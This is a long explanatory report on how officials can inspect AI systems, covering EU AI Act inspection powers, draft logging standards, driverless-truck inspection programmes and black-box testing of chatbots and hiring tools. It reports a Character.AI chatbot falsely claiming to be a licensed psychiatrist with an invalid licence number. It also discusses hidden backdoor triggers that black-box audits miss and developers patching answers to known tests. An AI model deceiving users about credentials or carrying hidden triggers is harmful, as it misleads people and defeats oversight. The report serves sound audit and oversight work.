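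For these systems, the Office's officials may enter business premises, copy records, question staff, and seal rooms or files during an inspection, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*. Where national law requires a court's approval, the judge may check whether the planned measures are arbitrary or excessive but not whether the inspection is necessary. The Office can also order a company to retain data, which would prevent a log from being deleted after six months.

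A national official who suspects a fault in one of these systems has to refer the case to the AI Office, which has up to four months to say whether it will act. The minimum retention period for logs is six months, so an official who waits for the answer before requesting them could lose much of the data.

The Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff, enough to examine a few large companies but not to visit employers. On 24 August, the Office sent model providers its first written questions, titled "Simple request for information", and asked providers of the most powerful models extra questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

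Under Article 75a, which covers AI systems, a company may decline a simple request but must not give false information. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, however, that model providers can be fined just for refusing an information request. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which may give inspectors better leads than companies' own answers.

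National authorities would make most visits, and it is unclear how many are ready. Brinsa (2026), in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, examined the Commission's list of national contacts as updated on 7 September. Brinsa gives no exact count, but reports that several of the 27 countries had not designated any authority and that a larger number still had to complete the formalities. A designated authority may also lack inspectors, so probably fewer countries could send someone to an employer today than the list suggests.

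### Two draft standards for logs

Two technical standards are meant to fill in what Article 12 leaves out. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI logging in general, and EN 18229-1 is a European standard that applies it to the AI Act. Both are voluntary. But once the EU has cited a European standard in its Official Journal, authorities must presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers, so most providers will probably follow it.

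The draft of the international standard, in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), makes risk the basis for choosing events. The provider decides which events the system should detect, which of those are relevant, and which relevant ones it should log. The draft groups the possible triggers under three headings:

- **Operation** includes software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, and users' requests and their outcomes. A résumé that the tool cannot read would belong here.
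- **Automated monitoring** includes signs of unwanted bias, inputs outside the system's intended domain, and drift, which is a gradual change in how well the model fits the data it receives.
- **Human oversight** includes manual interventions, such as a recruiter overriding a score.

According to VDE's summary, each log should contain times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. Most of the other details it lists describe errors, including the error code, its severity, what failed and how the system recovered. A system can give an unfair score without any such error, so a provider that logged mainly errors could produce a long log of little help to someone looking for discrimination.

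The draft also leaves the provider to work out how much protection the log needs against changes. Neither the draft nor Article 12 specifically requires a hash chain or digital signatures like those recorder designers have proposed for AI agents.

The European draft is closer to what an inspector needs. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* explains traceability as being able to reconstruct enough from the logs for an authority or provider to verify that the system was operating "in conformity with the version placed on the market" and within its intended purpose. Those are two of the main things a field official would want to establish. But this explanation is in a note to a definition, and notes in standards don't impose requirements.

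The European draft also requires the provider to keep logs if a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, until it is possible to identify the harm and trace its cause. The vendor itself assesses whether harm is irreversible, so this would help in the case of the career breaks only if the vendor accepts that losing a job opportunity is irreversible.

Neither European text was final in late 2026. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft and that the European one had gone out for comment. DIN, the German standards body, now calls the international text ISO/IEC 24970:2026 in *Artificial intelligence* (2026), which suggests ISO has published it or is about to. The same page still lists the European version as a final draft. CEN, the European standards committee, expects to publish EN 18229-1 on 30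 May 2027. Providers would then have about six months to build it into their products before the logging rules apply, and less if publication is delayed again.

### One reader for two makers' logs

Even with these standards, an official could not read two makers' logs with one tool. The international draft allows logs to consist of "structured, semi-structured, or unstructured data" and mentions screenshots as possible entries. An annex includes a data structure, but only as an example.

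Suppose two vendors record the same kind of event, the rejection of an applicant on 6 March 2028:

| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2028-03-06T14:05:00Z | 06.03.28 15:05 |
| Result | score 41, cut-off 60 | band C |
| Version | 3.2.1 | production |
| Change by a recruiter | none | H0 |

The two times refer to the same moment, but Vendor A uses universal time and Vendor B uses German winter time. A program that searched for scores below the cut-off would find Vendor A's entry but miss Vendor B's. It also couldn't tell which model Vendor B was using, since "production" refers to whatever model is running at the time. Vendor B could still argue that it had followed the draft, which recommends but doesn't require a standard time format. A specialist could work out what "band C" and "H0" mean from Vendor B's technical documents, which would have to describe the log's structure,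 but a field official with an hour to spare could not.

An authority could use those documents to write a converter for each product. With 40 hiring tools on the market, it would need 40 converters, and any vendor could break one by changing its log in an update. Car inspectors avoid this problem because code P0420 means the same thing on every make of car.

There are good reasons not to fix one log format for all AI. A face recognition camera and a credit scoring model have little in common, and according to the international draft, developers can't fully know what is worth logging until a system is running. Fixed lists also go out of date. Accident investigators now complain that the American list for crash recorders, which dates from 2006, doesn't give them enough data on driver assistance.

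These reasons are stronger for an accident investigation, where specialists have weeks to study an unfamiliar log, than for a spot inspection. They also don't rule out a common export format. German tills can store their data however the maker likes, as long as they can produce a copy in the tax administration's format. A similar rule for hiring tools could require a few fields, such as the time, the exact model version, the score, the cut-off and any change by a recruiter, and leave the rest of the log to the vendor. Such a rule might not need a new law, because the Act lets the Commission adopt common specifications if suitable standards are not available.

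Officials would also need a minimum list of events to log for each high-risk use, because a common format would not help if the vendor had never logged the score. The EU has written such a list for remote biometric identification, and one for recruitment would not be much harder to write.

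## Inspecting vehicles that drive themselves, 2021 to 2026

Driverless trucks bring officers into contact with AI without any new law on AI. Officers already have the authority to stop trucks and inspect them at weigh stations, but much of the inspection procedure needs a driver. Driverless trucks are no longer only prototypes. Holland & Knight (2026) report that the driverless truck developer Aurora Innovation had a network of 10 routes across the southern United States in July 2026, including Dallas to Laredo and Fort Worth to Phoenix. It planned to have roughly 200 fully driverless trucks by the end of the year.

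### A procedure that needs a driver

In a full roadside inspection, the driver hands over the papers, switches on the lamps and turn signals when asked, and presses the brake pedal while the inspector, underneath the truck, measures how far the brake rods move. When the cab is empty, there is nobody to do the driver's part. An inspector also has good reason not to crawl under the truck, because software controls whether it moves and there is nobody to exchange hand signals with.

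Inspectors have a procedure, the Level V inspection, for trucks without a driver present. But Sutula and Sova (2023) point out in *CAV & Trucking* that it requires access to the cab. The company would therefore have to send someone, and on a long stretch of interstate, the nearest employee could be hours away.

CVSA, which writes the inspection procedure, set up a working group on the problem in September 2018. The group went through every step of the inspection to see which ones a machine could do, and drew up eight options. It chose two:

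- Some automated trucks still need a human driver, at least to take over when the system asks. For these, the group kept the ordinary inspection and added a check of a dashboard lamp that shows whether the system is on. Requiring the lamp would take a new federal rule.
- Other trucks need no human driver, at least within set conditions. The group considered these incompatible with roadside inspection and designed a new programme for them.

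### Inspection before departure

CVSA's board approved the new programme, the Enhanced Commercial Motor Vehicle Inspection Program, in September 2022. It moves the inspection from the roadside to the place where the trip begins. CVSA (2025) describes the current version, which works as follows:

1. A trained inspector checks the truck, the trailer and the way the cargo is secured. The truck may not leave with any defect.
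2. The inspector uploads the result to a CVSA database before the truck enters a public road. The record includes the time and place, the inspector's name, the odometer reading, the weight and every line of the checklist.
3. As the truck approaches a weigh station, it transmits a message that its driving system is engaged. The station's screening software then retrieves the inspection and makes it available to the officers.
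4. If the inspection is less than 24 hours old, the truck may drive past. After that it needs another inspection on the way, which starts a new 24-hour period.

CVSA calls the result an "electronic decal". It is valid for 24 hours, while the decal on an ordinary truck is valid for three months. Twenty-four hours is still enough for long trips. Fort Worth to Phoenix is about 1,000 miles, or about 16 hours at 65 miles per hour, so a driverless truck could cover it on one inspection. A human driver would have to stop for the night after 11 hours of driving.

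According to Heavy Duty Trucking, the safety message was meant to show officers that a moving truck had passed its inspection, whether its automated driving systems "as a whole" were in working order, and whether it was within its operational design domain. That domain is the set of conditions for which the developer designed the system, such as certain roads, speeds and weather.

Under the original plan, officers would stop a self-driving truck on the road only if they saw an imminent hazard, or inspect it after a crash. CVSA's *Operational Policy 20*, approved in May 2025, also allows stops for traffic violations and for exceeding size or weight limits. The officer finds the company's contact details on the side of the truck, and a company official provides the documents. The officer then records a Level IV inspection, which covers one particular item, so the inspection presumably concerns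 only the fault that prompted the stop.

Some of the driver's other duties were harder to replace. A truck with hazardous materials carries papers listing what is in the trailer, which a driver can hand to firefighters or explain. CVSA's *Enhanced Inspection Program for ADS vehicles* (2024) still did not settle whether these papers should be on the truck or in a database. The 2025 version of the inspection record shows whether hazardous materials are on board.

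### Trials in Texas and on a test track

Kodiak, a developer of driverless trucks, was the first company to try the programme on public roads. According to Kodiak Robotics (2023), the company worked with the Texas Department of Public Safety and Drivewyze, which supplies connected services to trucks. Transport Dive reports that the pilot began in April 2023. Kodiak entered its own inspection results into Drivewyze's system, which sent a sample safety message to officers at participating sites.

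A pilot like this can show that the message arrives and that officers can read it. It provides little evidence about whether trucks that had passed inspection were in better condition than others. It probably gave officers little practice with empty cabs, because Kodiak was still preparing for driverless commercial operations in September 2026.

Researchers tested more of the encounter on a closed track. They extended open-source driving software and ran it on an automated truck in six situations, including a weigh station visit and a meeting with police. The truck sent its safety data over the mobile phone network to a roadside computer and a weigh-station bypass service. It also detected a police vehicle's flashing light bar and pulled over or moved over as required. The test suggests that the problem of stopping a driverless truck can be solved, though one truck on a closed track can't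 show how reliably this would work in heavy traffic or rain.

Use on public roads is spreading beyond Texas. Heavy Duty Trucking's *PrePass, Kodiak Connect Driverless Trucks to Roadside Enforcement* (2026) describes a connection, starting in Texas and Louisiana, between Kodiak's trucks and PrePass, another bypass service. Through it, officers can verify the inspection, let the truck pass or send it other instructions. FleetOwner's *PrePass integrates autonomous truck inspections with roadside screening systems* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as Kodiak's target for driverless commercial service.

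### A federal rule seven years in preparation

FMCSA first asked for public comment on rules for driverless trucks in May 2019, in *Safe Integration of Automated Driving Systems-Equipped Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2019), and asked again in February 2023. A formal proposal covering inspection and maintenance was then due in December 2024, according to Land Line's *Automated driving system proposal slated for 2024* (2024). FMCSA had still not issued it as of September 2026, according to Lockridge's *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking* (2026).

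That month the US Department of Transportation published a national strategy for automated vehicles. *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026) says the strategy creates no binding obligations but confirms that FMCSA is working on the rule and that the department is developing a framework for how emergency crews should deal with driverless trucks. States keep their authority over traffic enforcement.

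Meanwhile, the department is dealing with some of the old rules one at a time. A driver whose truck breaks down must normally walk back along the road and set out warning triangles. *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reports that in October 2026 FMCSA gave driverless trucks a five-year exemption that lets them use flashing beacons instead. OOIDA, an association of independent truck drivers, questioned whether the beacons are as safe.

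Without a federal rule, the enhanced inspection is essentially an arrangement between companies and the states that accept it. CVSA can write the procedure and train people to follow it, but it cannot require companies to use it.

### The company inspects its own trucks

The inspector who approves a driverless truck usually works for the company that operates it. This arrangement deserves suspicion after the frauds involving self-certified electronic logs. An employee who finds a worn tire knows that reporting it will delay a load.

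CVSA relies on training and record-keeping. Inspectors take a 40-hour course and need 85% to pass the exam. To stay certified, they must carry out 32 inspections a year, attend annual training and pass another exam with 90%. Of the 33 people who registered for the first course, in February 2023, 20 became certified inspectors, which suggests the course is not a formality. Each inspection record also names the inspector, so an officer who later finds an old defect knows whom to ask.

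The police had practical reasons to agree. Chris Nordloh, a major in the Texas Department of Public Safety and then CVSA's president, said the procedure would give officers the information they need to trust these trucks, according to Overdrive's *CVSA launches new autonomous truck inspection program*. Officers also avoid dealing with an empty cab at a busy weigh station. The programme also compares well with the practice for human drivers. They inspect their own trucks before a trip, usually with less training, and the truck may then go months without a roadside inspection.

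For the companies, the main benefit is that trucks keep moving. A routine stop that takes a human driver half an hour could delay a driverless truck much longer if a technician had to come out. Chas Wurster of PrePass says the next barrier to driverless trucking "isn't inside the truck" but in the infrastructure around it, which PrePass sells. Companies also had some influence on the inspectors' training. Sutula and Sova report that developers and carriers attended a trial run of the course in May 2022 and that CVSA then revised it in response to feedback.

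Officers can still check the company's work by inspecting trucks at random at the terminals where the company inspects them. These checks test the inspector better than roadside ones, because a defect found on the road may have developed since departure. A truck that has just passed inspection should have no defects, so any that officers find count against the inspector. A fairly small sample is informative. If one truck in ten left with a defect, officers who checked 30 at random would have only about a 4% chance of finding no defects.

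But terminal checks miss anything that goes wrong in the 24 hours after them, and company staff may see the officers arrive. For driverless trucks, CVSA has given up the random roadside re-inspections that it allows for ordinary trucks with decals. These re-inspections would be worth restoring for a small sample of driverless trucks, even if a technician had to meet the officer at the weigh station.

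Weight is the exception, because scales under the surface of some roads let officers measure it independently as the truck passes. If a company uploads 78,000 pounds and the scale reads 84,000, officers have a reason to visit the company's terminal and weigh its trucks properly. The difference alone does not count as a violation, because these scales are less precise than fixed ones. Companies know where the scales are, so a dishonest one might choose routes that avoid them.

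A shortage of inspectors could also become a problem. CVSA had certified 49 by May 2024 and 68 by June 2025. If each inspection took 40 minutes, a fleet of 200 trucks would need about 133 hours of inspections a day, or 19 inspectors working seven hours each. A fleet of 10,000 would need about 950 inspectors on duty every day. Companies would then have a strong incentive to ask for shorter inspections or longer intervals between them.

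### What "functioning" leaves out

The enhanced inspection covers brakes, tires, lamps and cargo, but a driverless truck with perfect brakes can still apply them too late. Suppose a truck tends to drift over the lane marking when the sun is low because of a flaw in its software. Its safety message will still be favourable if the truck has passed its inspection, its driving system reports no fault, and it is on a permitted road in permitted weather.

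CVSA once considered a more detailed message. In Heavy Duty Trucking's *CVSA ponders driverless truck enforcement*, a speaker named Schaefer suggests sending data on brakes, lights and tires along with confirmation of the inspection, which he calls "trust and verify". The data would reveal a tire that lost pressure ten hours into the trip, but it would come from the truck's own sensors and still would not cover how well the truck drives.

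Officers could do little with data on driving quality anyway, because there is no federal standard for how well an automated system must drive. The out-of-service criteria set a limit for defective brakes, but no equivalent limit exists for late braking or poor lane keeping. CVSA's working group concluded that such standards were needed. According to Fischer, NHTSA is preparing an advance notice on minimum standards, an early step in which the agency asks for comments before proposing any rule.

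Police can watch a self-driving truck on the road without access to its software. An officer who follows one for ten minutes at 65 miles per hour sees about 11 miles of driving, which is enough to notice constant drifting. But if the software makes a dangerous mistake only once in 10,000 miles, the officer has about a 0.1% chance of seeing it. Finding such faults takes crash reports and data from the whole fleet.

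When an officer does see an automated truck make a mistake, such as a bad lane change, it may matter more than a human driver's because every truck with the same software version may repeat it. Fischer notes that a traffic violation by an automated vehicle can also be evidence of a safety defect, which is NHTSA's responsibility. State police would therefore need a routine way to send NHTSA their observations and the software version.

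That software version may be hard to establish. CVSA's list of database fields includes the licence plate and odometer reading but has no separate entry for the driving software. An ordinary inspection record identifies the driver, which in this case is the software. If a company installed an update at noon, the morning's inspection could remain valid until the next day, even though different software was now driving the truck. Adding the version number to the record and the safety message would take little effort, and officers could then require a new check after a major update.

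### Trucks that send nothing

The screening software at a weigh station treats a truck according to what it transmits:

| Message from the truck | Treatment at the weigh station |
|---|---|
| Driving system engaged | Officers can see the inspection, and the truck may pass if it is valid |
| Driving system not engaged | Normal screening, as for any truck with a human driver |
| No message | Officers assume a human driver with the system off |

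The default in the last row is sensible in that a company gains nothing by switching off the transmitter, since a truck that sends no message loses its right to drive past. Any other default would also cause constant false alarms, because nearly all trucks on the road have human drivers and send no message.

The assumption is least useful when something has gone wrong. If a driverless truck's radio fails, officers will expect a driver who can follow directions, answer questions and work the brakes. They may not discover that the cab is empty until the truck stops in the inspection lane or fails to stop. A fault serious enough to disable the radio might also affect other systems, so officers would particularly want to know about such a truck.

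A truck could also falsely report that its driving system was engaged. This could help a human driver who had run out of legal hours, because officers would then probably let the truck pass without looking at the log. Seeing a person in the cab would not show that the report was false, since companies also put people in automated trucks to supervise them. There is no public evidence that anyone has tried this, but carriers have invented second drivers for the same reason.

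A visible signal would help in both cases. In October 2026 NHTSA proposed allowing blue-green lamps that show when a vehicle is driving itself (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal*). An officer who saw the lamps on a truck that transmitted nothing would know that its radio had probably failed. The lamps would be less useful against deliberate fraud, because the company could make the same false system control both the lamps and the message. Officers also couldn't conclude anything from the absence of lamps unless the lamps were compulsory.

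### A record of who was driving

The American safety message shows officers whether the system is driving as the truck passes, while UN rules require a record of who was driving earlier. UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers automated lane keeping, in which the vehicle drives itself on motorways but may ask the driver to take over. It first applied to cars at up to 60 km/h, and later amendments extended it to trucks and buses and raised the limit to 130 km/h.

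Every vehicle with such a system must have a data storage system for automated driving, or DSSAD. Unlike a crash recorder, this system stores a short, dated entry whenever control changes or something important happens:

- The automated system switches on or off.
- The system asks the driver to take over.
- The driver overrides the system, for example by steering or braking.
- The system begins an emergency manoeuvre, or stops the vehicle because nobody has taken over.
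- The vehicle detects a collision or a serious fault.

The software version at the time of each event must also be identifiable. The regulation gives 2,500 entries as an example of sufficient storage, meant to cover about six months of use. Once storage is full, new entries replace the oldest. Investigators can read the entries through the standard diagnostic port, even after a severe crash.

Suppose the record of a crashed car shows that the system switched on at 14:05:10, signalled the driver to take over at 14:31:02 and switched off at 14:31:09, when the driver turned the wheel. The car detected a collision at 14:31:11. The driver was therefore in control when the car crashed, but had been for only two seconds. An investigator would need other data to judge whether the system had signalled too late.

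This record is more useful for spot inspections than a crash recorder because it covers ordinary trips. If police stop a driver who was watching a film on the motorway, the entries could show whether the automated system was on at the time. Under the regulation, however, national law governs access to the entries, so the police may need permission to read them.

For a truck with no driver on board, a list of handovers would be short and not very informative. The more important entries would cover software changes and actions by people outside the truck, such as a remote operator telling it to drive around an obstacle. Fischer mentions a UN global technical regulation on automated driving for 2026, which NHTSA has helped shape, and new voluntary American guidance that should address remote operation and software updates. Regulation 157 does not apply in the United States, where manufacturers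 certify their own vehicles. An American officer who wants to know who or what was driving a truck an hour ago would therefore have to ask the company.

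## Testing a deployed AI system from outside, 2024 to 2026

Officials can judge a chatbot or a hiring tool by using it, much as police can judge a driverless truck by following it. This black-box access requires no help from the company, and in the EU officials may use a cover identity. A single answer can reveal some faults, but others appear only as a pattern across hundreds or thousands of answers.

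### A chatbot with a medical licence

On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania sued the company behind Character.AI, a service where users create chatbot characters for others to talk to. The evidence includes a conversation that any member of the public could have had. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how a state investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, which the site described as a doctor of psychiatry.

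The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired. The chatbot mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked if it could assess whether medication would help, it replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor." It claimed to have a degree from Imperial College London and a British registration. He then asked whether it was also licensed in Pennsylvania. It said yes and gave the number PS306189, which is not a valid medical licence number there.

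One conversation could be enough because state law forbids offering medical care without a licence, and the state can go to court without showing that anyone was hurt. The investigator could also check the answer independently because his department licenses doctors.

His method had some weaknesses. He registered with his government email address, which could have revealed that he worked for the government, though it evidently did not make the chatbot more careful. He also asked a leading question, and chatbots tend to agree with their users. Users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times by 17 April, but one conversation can't show how many users received the same false claim.

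Levy (2026), in *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI*, reports that Character.AI declined to comment on the lawsuit but said it posts disclaimers that characters are not real people and that users should treat what they say as fiction. An official who runs such a test should therefore save the whole screen, including any disclaimers, so a court can judge what a user would have seen.

The lawsuit was the first to result from a wider state investigation. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI* says that the department has set up a 12-member AI task force and that the public can report chatbots by form, hotline or email. Investigators could use these reports to choose which of the service's more than 18 million characters to try first.

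### Voting advice in the Netherlands

A week before the Dutch parliamentary election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority warned voters not to choose a party on a chatbot's advice. It had tested four chatbots, and they often recommended the same two parties whatever the user asked, according to International IDEA, a pro-democracy organisation. The University of Amsterdam (2025) reports that the authority compared the chatbots with two established online voting guides, Kieskompas and StemWijzer. The top match was either the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA in more than 56% of cases, and in over 80% for one chatbot. Some other parties hardly ever appeared, even when the voter's views matched theirs perfectly.

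A single answer would have shown nothing, because each of those two parties is the right match for some voters. The authority needed many test cases and a good idea of the right answer to each. The university names ten parties in all, so if each had been the right match equally often, the two favourites together should have come top in about 20% of cases.

This method doesn't transfer directly to hiring tools, because nobody can say with the same confidence what score a résumé deserves. An official can still change one detail of a résumé and see whether the score changes.

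### How New York City checks its hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use an automated hiring tool to have it audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit, and tell applicants that they use the tool and which qualities it assesses. The city can fine them up to $1,500 per violation per day. An official could check for the summary and the notice in a few minutes by looking at the employer's website and starting a job application.

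The state comptroller's audit of December 2025 found that the city did even this kind of check badly. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, DLA Piper reports. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results.

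In this comparison, the city and the state both read documents that companies had published, and neither ran a hiring tool. The state simply read the documents more closely. The city did not use its formal workbook for such reviews or consult its own technology office, though it could have. Roadside inspectors, by contrast, have to work through a fixed list for every truck.

The 32 companies were also easier to check, since all of them had published an audit. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of only 19 published audits in the law's first six months. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives its output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer can therefore say that its recruiters treat the score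 as one factor among several, and an outsider can't tell whether this is true.

An official in the recruiter's office could check whether the tool's score decides who gets an interview. In the imagined visit to an employer, the cut-off was 60. If none of the last 30 applicants who scored below it got an interview, the score is probably making the decision. If recruiters overruled the tool for one in ten of these applicants, 30 in a row would go without an interview only about 4% of the time.

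The city relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the state's test calls to its 311 hotline never reached the right department. In one case the hotline told the caller to complain to the employer. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, which is weak evidence of compliance if complaints don't reach it. It cited limited resources and accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Timko and Schmidt report that it refused to study why complaints were so rare, to set up ways of finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the violations the state had found.

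The department agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. A demonstration would come close to a spot inspection, but much depends on who chooses the job applications. The tool will work on examples the vendor has prepared, so the official would learn more by picking a few of last month's applications at random and having the recruiter score them again with the tool.

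The city gave these answers before Sam Levine, former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department in early 2026. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the department now has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and algorithmic decisions are among its early priorities. The new division could help because structured reviews often reveal violations that individual complaints do not, as Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) points out.

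Even a careful review of a published audit leaves many questions unanswered. Cen and Alur note that the city's rules require enough data for "statistically significant" results but do not define how to calculate them. Employers may omit some periods of past data if they disclose the omission, and it is unclear whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. Two honest auditors could therefore publish different impact ratios for the same tool.

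Connecticut has chosen to require notices instead of bias audits. From October 2027, employers there must tell applicants an AI tool's trade name, its purpose, what personal data it uses, and where the data come from. An official who reads the notice would at least know which product to test.

### How many queries are enough

Suppose an official asks a chatbot 300 questions and sees no failure. The chatbot could still have a 1% failure rate, because a chatbot with that rate would answer all 300 questions without a failure about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). The official can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 1%. When a test finds no failures, dividing 3 by the number of answers gives this upper limit approximately, so 30 answers without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 10%.

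The same arithmetic gives the chance of seeing a fault at least once:

| How often the fault occurs | 30 queries | 300 queries | 3,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 answer in 10 | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 answer in 100 | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1 answer in 1,000 | 3% | 26% | 95% |

An official who types each query and reads the answer might manage 30 an hour. A script could send 3,000 if the service allows it, but a person or another program then has to find the failures among the answers. That is easy if the fault is a missing warning and hard if it is bad medical advice. The table's figures also depend on the queries resembling those of ordinary users. For example, 3,000 questions in English will miss a fault that affects only questions in Portuguese.

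Comparing two groups takes more data. Suppose a hiring tool selects 20% of men and 15% of women, an impact ratio of 0.75. The official wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap (the test's power), using a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no gap. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Multiply each selection rate by the corresponding rejection rate and add the results: 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.2875.
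2. Multiply by 7.85, a constant that depends on the two error rates, which gives 2.257.
3. Divide by the square of the gap, 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025.

The official would need about 900 applications from each group to have a good chance of detecting the gap. With 50 from each, the chance would be only about 10%.

Testing with matched pairs takes far fewer résumés. The official submits each résumé twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's, and changes nothing else. Suppose the tool has no randomness, and a woman's name turns acceptance into rejection in 5% of pairs and never does the reverse. About 160 pairs then give the same 80% chance of detection. Six changed results, all in the same direction, would be enough evidence, because chance would produce that only about 3% of the time. But the pairs test only the detail that the official changes. A tool that ignores names but marks down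 career breaks would pass, though it might still select fewer women.

An agency that tests 1,000 fair tools at a 5% false alarm rate will wrongly suspect about 50 of them. Repeating the test on those 50 with new applications should clear all but two or three.

Cen and Alur compare this kind of test to a legal presumption, which stands until the evidence against it is strong enough. If the law presumes that a tool is fair, 30 queries will rarely be enough to prove otherwise, so a short visit will nearly always end in the provider's favour. If the provider has to show that its tool fails less than once in 100 times, it needs about 300 results with no failures, and missing data counts against it. A legislature's choice between these presumptions could matter more than the length of the visit.

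Working by hand for an hour, an official can find missing documents and large or frequent faults:

| Fault | Test | Can an official find it in an hour? |
|---|---|---|
| No notice, or no recent audit summary | Visit the website and start an application | Yes |
| A chatbot often claims a licence it lacks | Ask several times and check the register | Yes |
| One résumé gets very different scores | Submit it 20 times | Yes |
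| A name changes half of all results, always in the same direction | Submit 15 matched pairs | Probably (85% chance) |
| The tool selects 20% of one group and 15% of another | Submit 900 applications from each | Only with a script |
| One answer in 1,000 is dangerous | Send 3,000 queries | Only with a script |
| A secret phrase guarantees a high score | Guess the phrase | Almost never |

### The dispute over black-box audits

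The secret phrase is an example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes what a model does. Black-box tests are unreliable at finding backdoors, according to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). Auditors can't try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter, and their results depend on those guesses.

An auditor who has the model's weights can calculate which small changes to an input would push the output towards a failure, and search in that direction. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether it has a harmful ability that normally stays hidden. Neither method is certain to find a backdoor, but both extend the search well beyond what queries alone can reach.

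Cen and Alur value black-box access for the quality of its evidence, because an output is something the system has done, whereas training data and code suggest what it might do. Black-box testing also has considerable practical advantages for a field official. It requires less technical skill, and the same test works on different makers' tools, even after a maker has replaced its model.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Cen and Alur call black-box access the minimum and accept that some audits need more. Casper and colleagues ask what a rigorous audit needs. A one-hour visit is not a rigorous audit, so some of their objections matter less for it. For example, they point out that a black-box tester can't study a model separately from the filter that screens its answers. An official who wants to know what the public receives can test the two together, although an engineer repairing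 the system would need to separate them.

Another of their objections, more serious for officials, is that a developer who knows the test can correct the system's answers to it without fixing the underlying fault. This undermines one of the advantages Cen and Alur describe, because the more widely an agency uses a standard test, the sooner every developer will know it. An agency could standardise the method and keep changing the queries, much as the EPA added unpublished emissions tests to its standard ones after the Volkswagen scandal.

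Companies have an interest in how this dispute ends. In 2021 Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than reading its source code, and gave input and output testing as an example. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. They also describe a compromise in which auditors can run any analysis on a model but cannot copy its weights. Specialists could use such access when a field official's test raises a suspicion.

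*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic objection, that no theory links a model's answers on a test to its later answers. With cars, physics links speed to force, so a car that withstands a crash at 50 km/h will also withstand one at lower speeds. In the paper's hypothetical example, a regulator tests a talking toy with six requests, some of them dangerous. All the dangerous ones happen to contain the word "help", so a toy that refuses every request with that word gets a perfect score. The same toy may then give bomb-making instructions to a child who asks without saying "help".

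Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that no test of such a model, however large, can show how it will behave in future, so they would require human approval for high-risk decisions. But a pollster can estimate an election result from a random sample without knowing why people vote as they do. If an official draws 300 of last month's applications at random and finds no scoring errors, errors were rare last month, whatever goes on inside the model. The imagined toy passes because the regulator made up a few requests that happened to share a pattern.

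An estimate from random sampling applies only to similar applications and the same version of the tool. It does not protect against people who search for unusual inputs that break the system, and the missing theory does matter there. The official also needs real applications to sample from, which have to come from the employer or the log because a customer's account does not provide them.

Another approach is to divide the tests between public and private bodies. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) studies nine American inspection and audit systems, including those for aircraft and medical software. It suggests that public bodies should carry out the tests of advanced AI that need deeper access, because these involve sensitive information and serious risks. Private auditors could do black-box tests more efficiently under public oversight. New York's hiring law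 already relies on private auditors, and experience with it suggests that the oversight is the difficult part. An agency that can run a few black-box tests itself is better able to notice a poor audit.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun are cautious about what such tests can prove after something has gone wrong. In their example, a financial assistant makes an unauthorised payment. A regulator sees only inputs, outputs and timing, and may have to study a substitute model that imitates the real one, so the regulator's findings about the cause deserve less confidence than those of the provider or the firm. This limitation matters less in a spot inspection, where the official first needs to know whether the system misbehaves and can leave the cause to others.

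### Checking whether the model has changed

A test result applies only to the model that produced it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that unannounced updates by the provider can make a black-box test impossible to repeat. They recommend saving the inputs, outputs, times and version number. The version number is only what the provider's system reports, though statistical tests offer a partial check on it.

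Two copies of one language model will not always give the same answer, because of randomness, but with the same settings they should give each answer at about the same rate as each other. Suppose an official asks a trusted copy of the model and the service the same yes-or-no question 100 times each. The trusted copy answers yes 70 times and the service 50 times. If both were the same model, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 200 tries.

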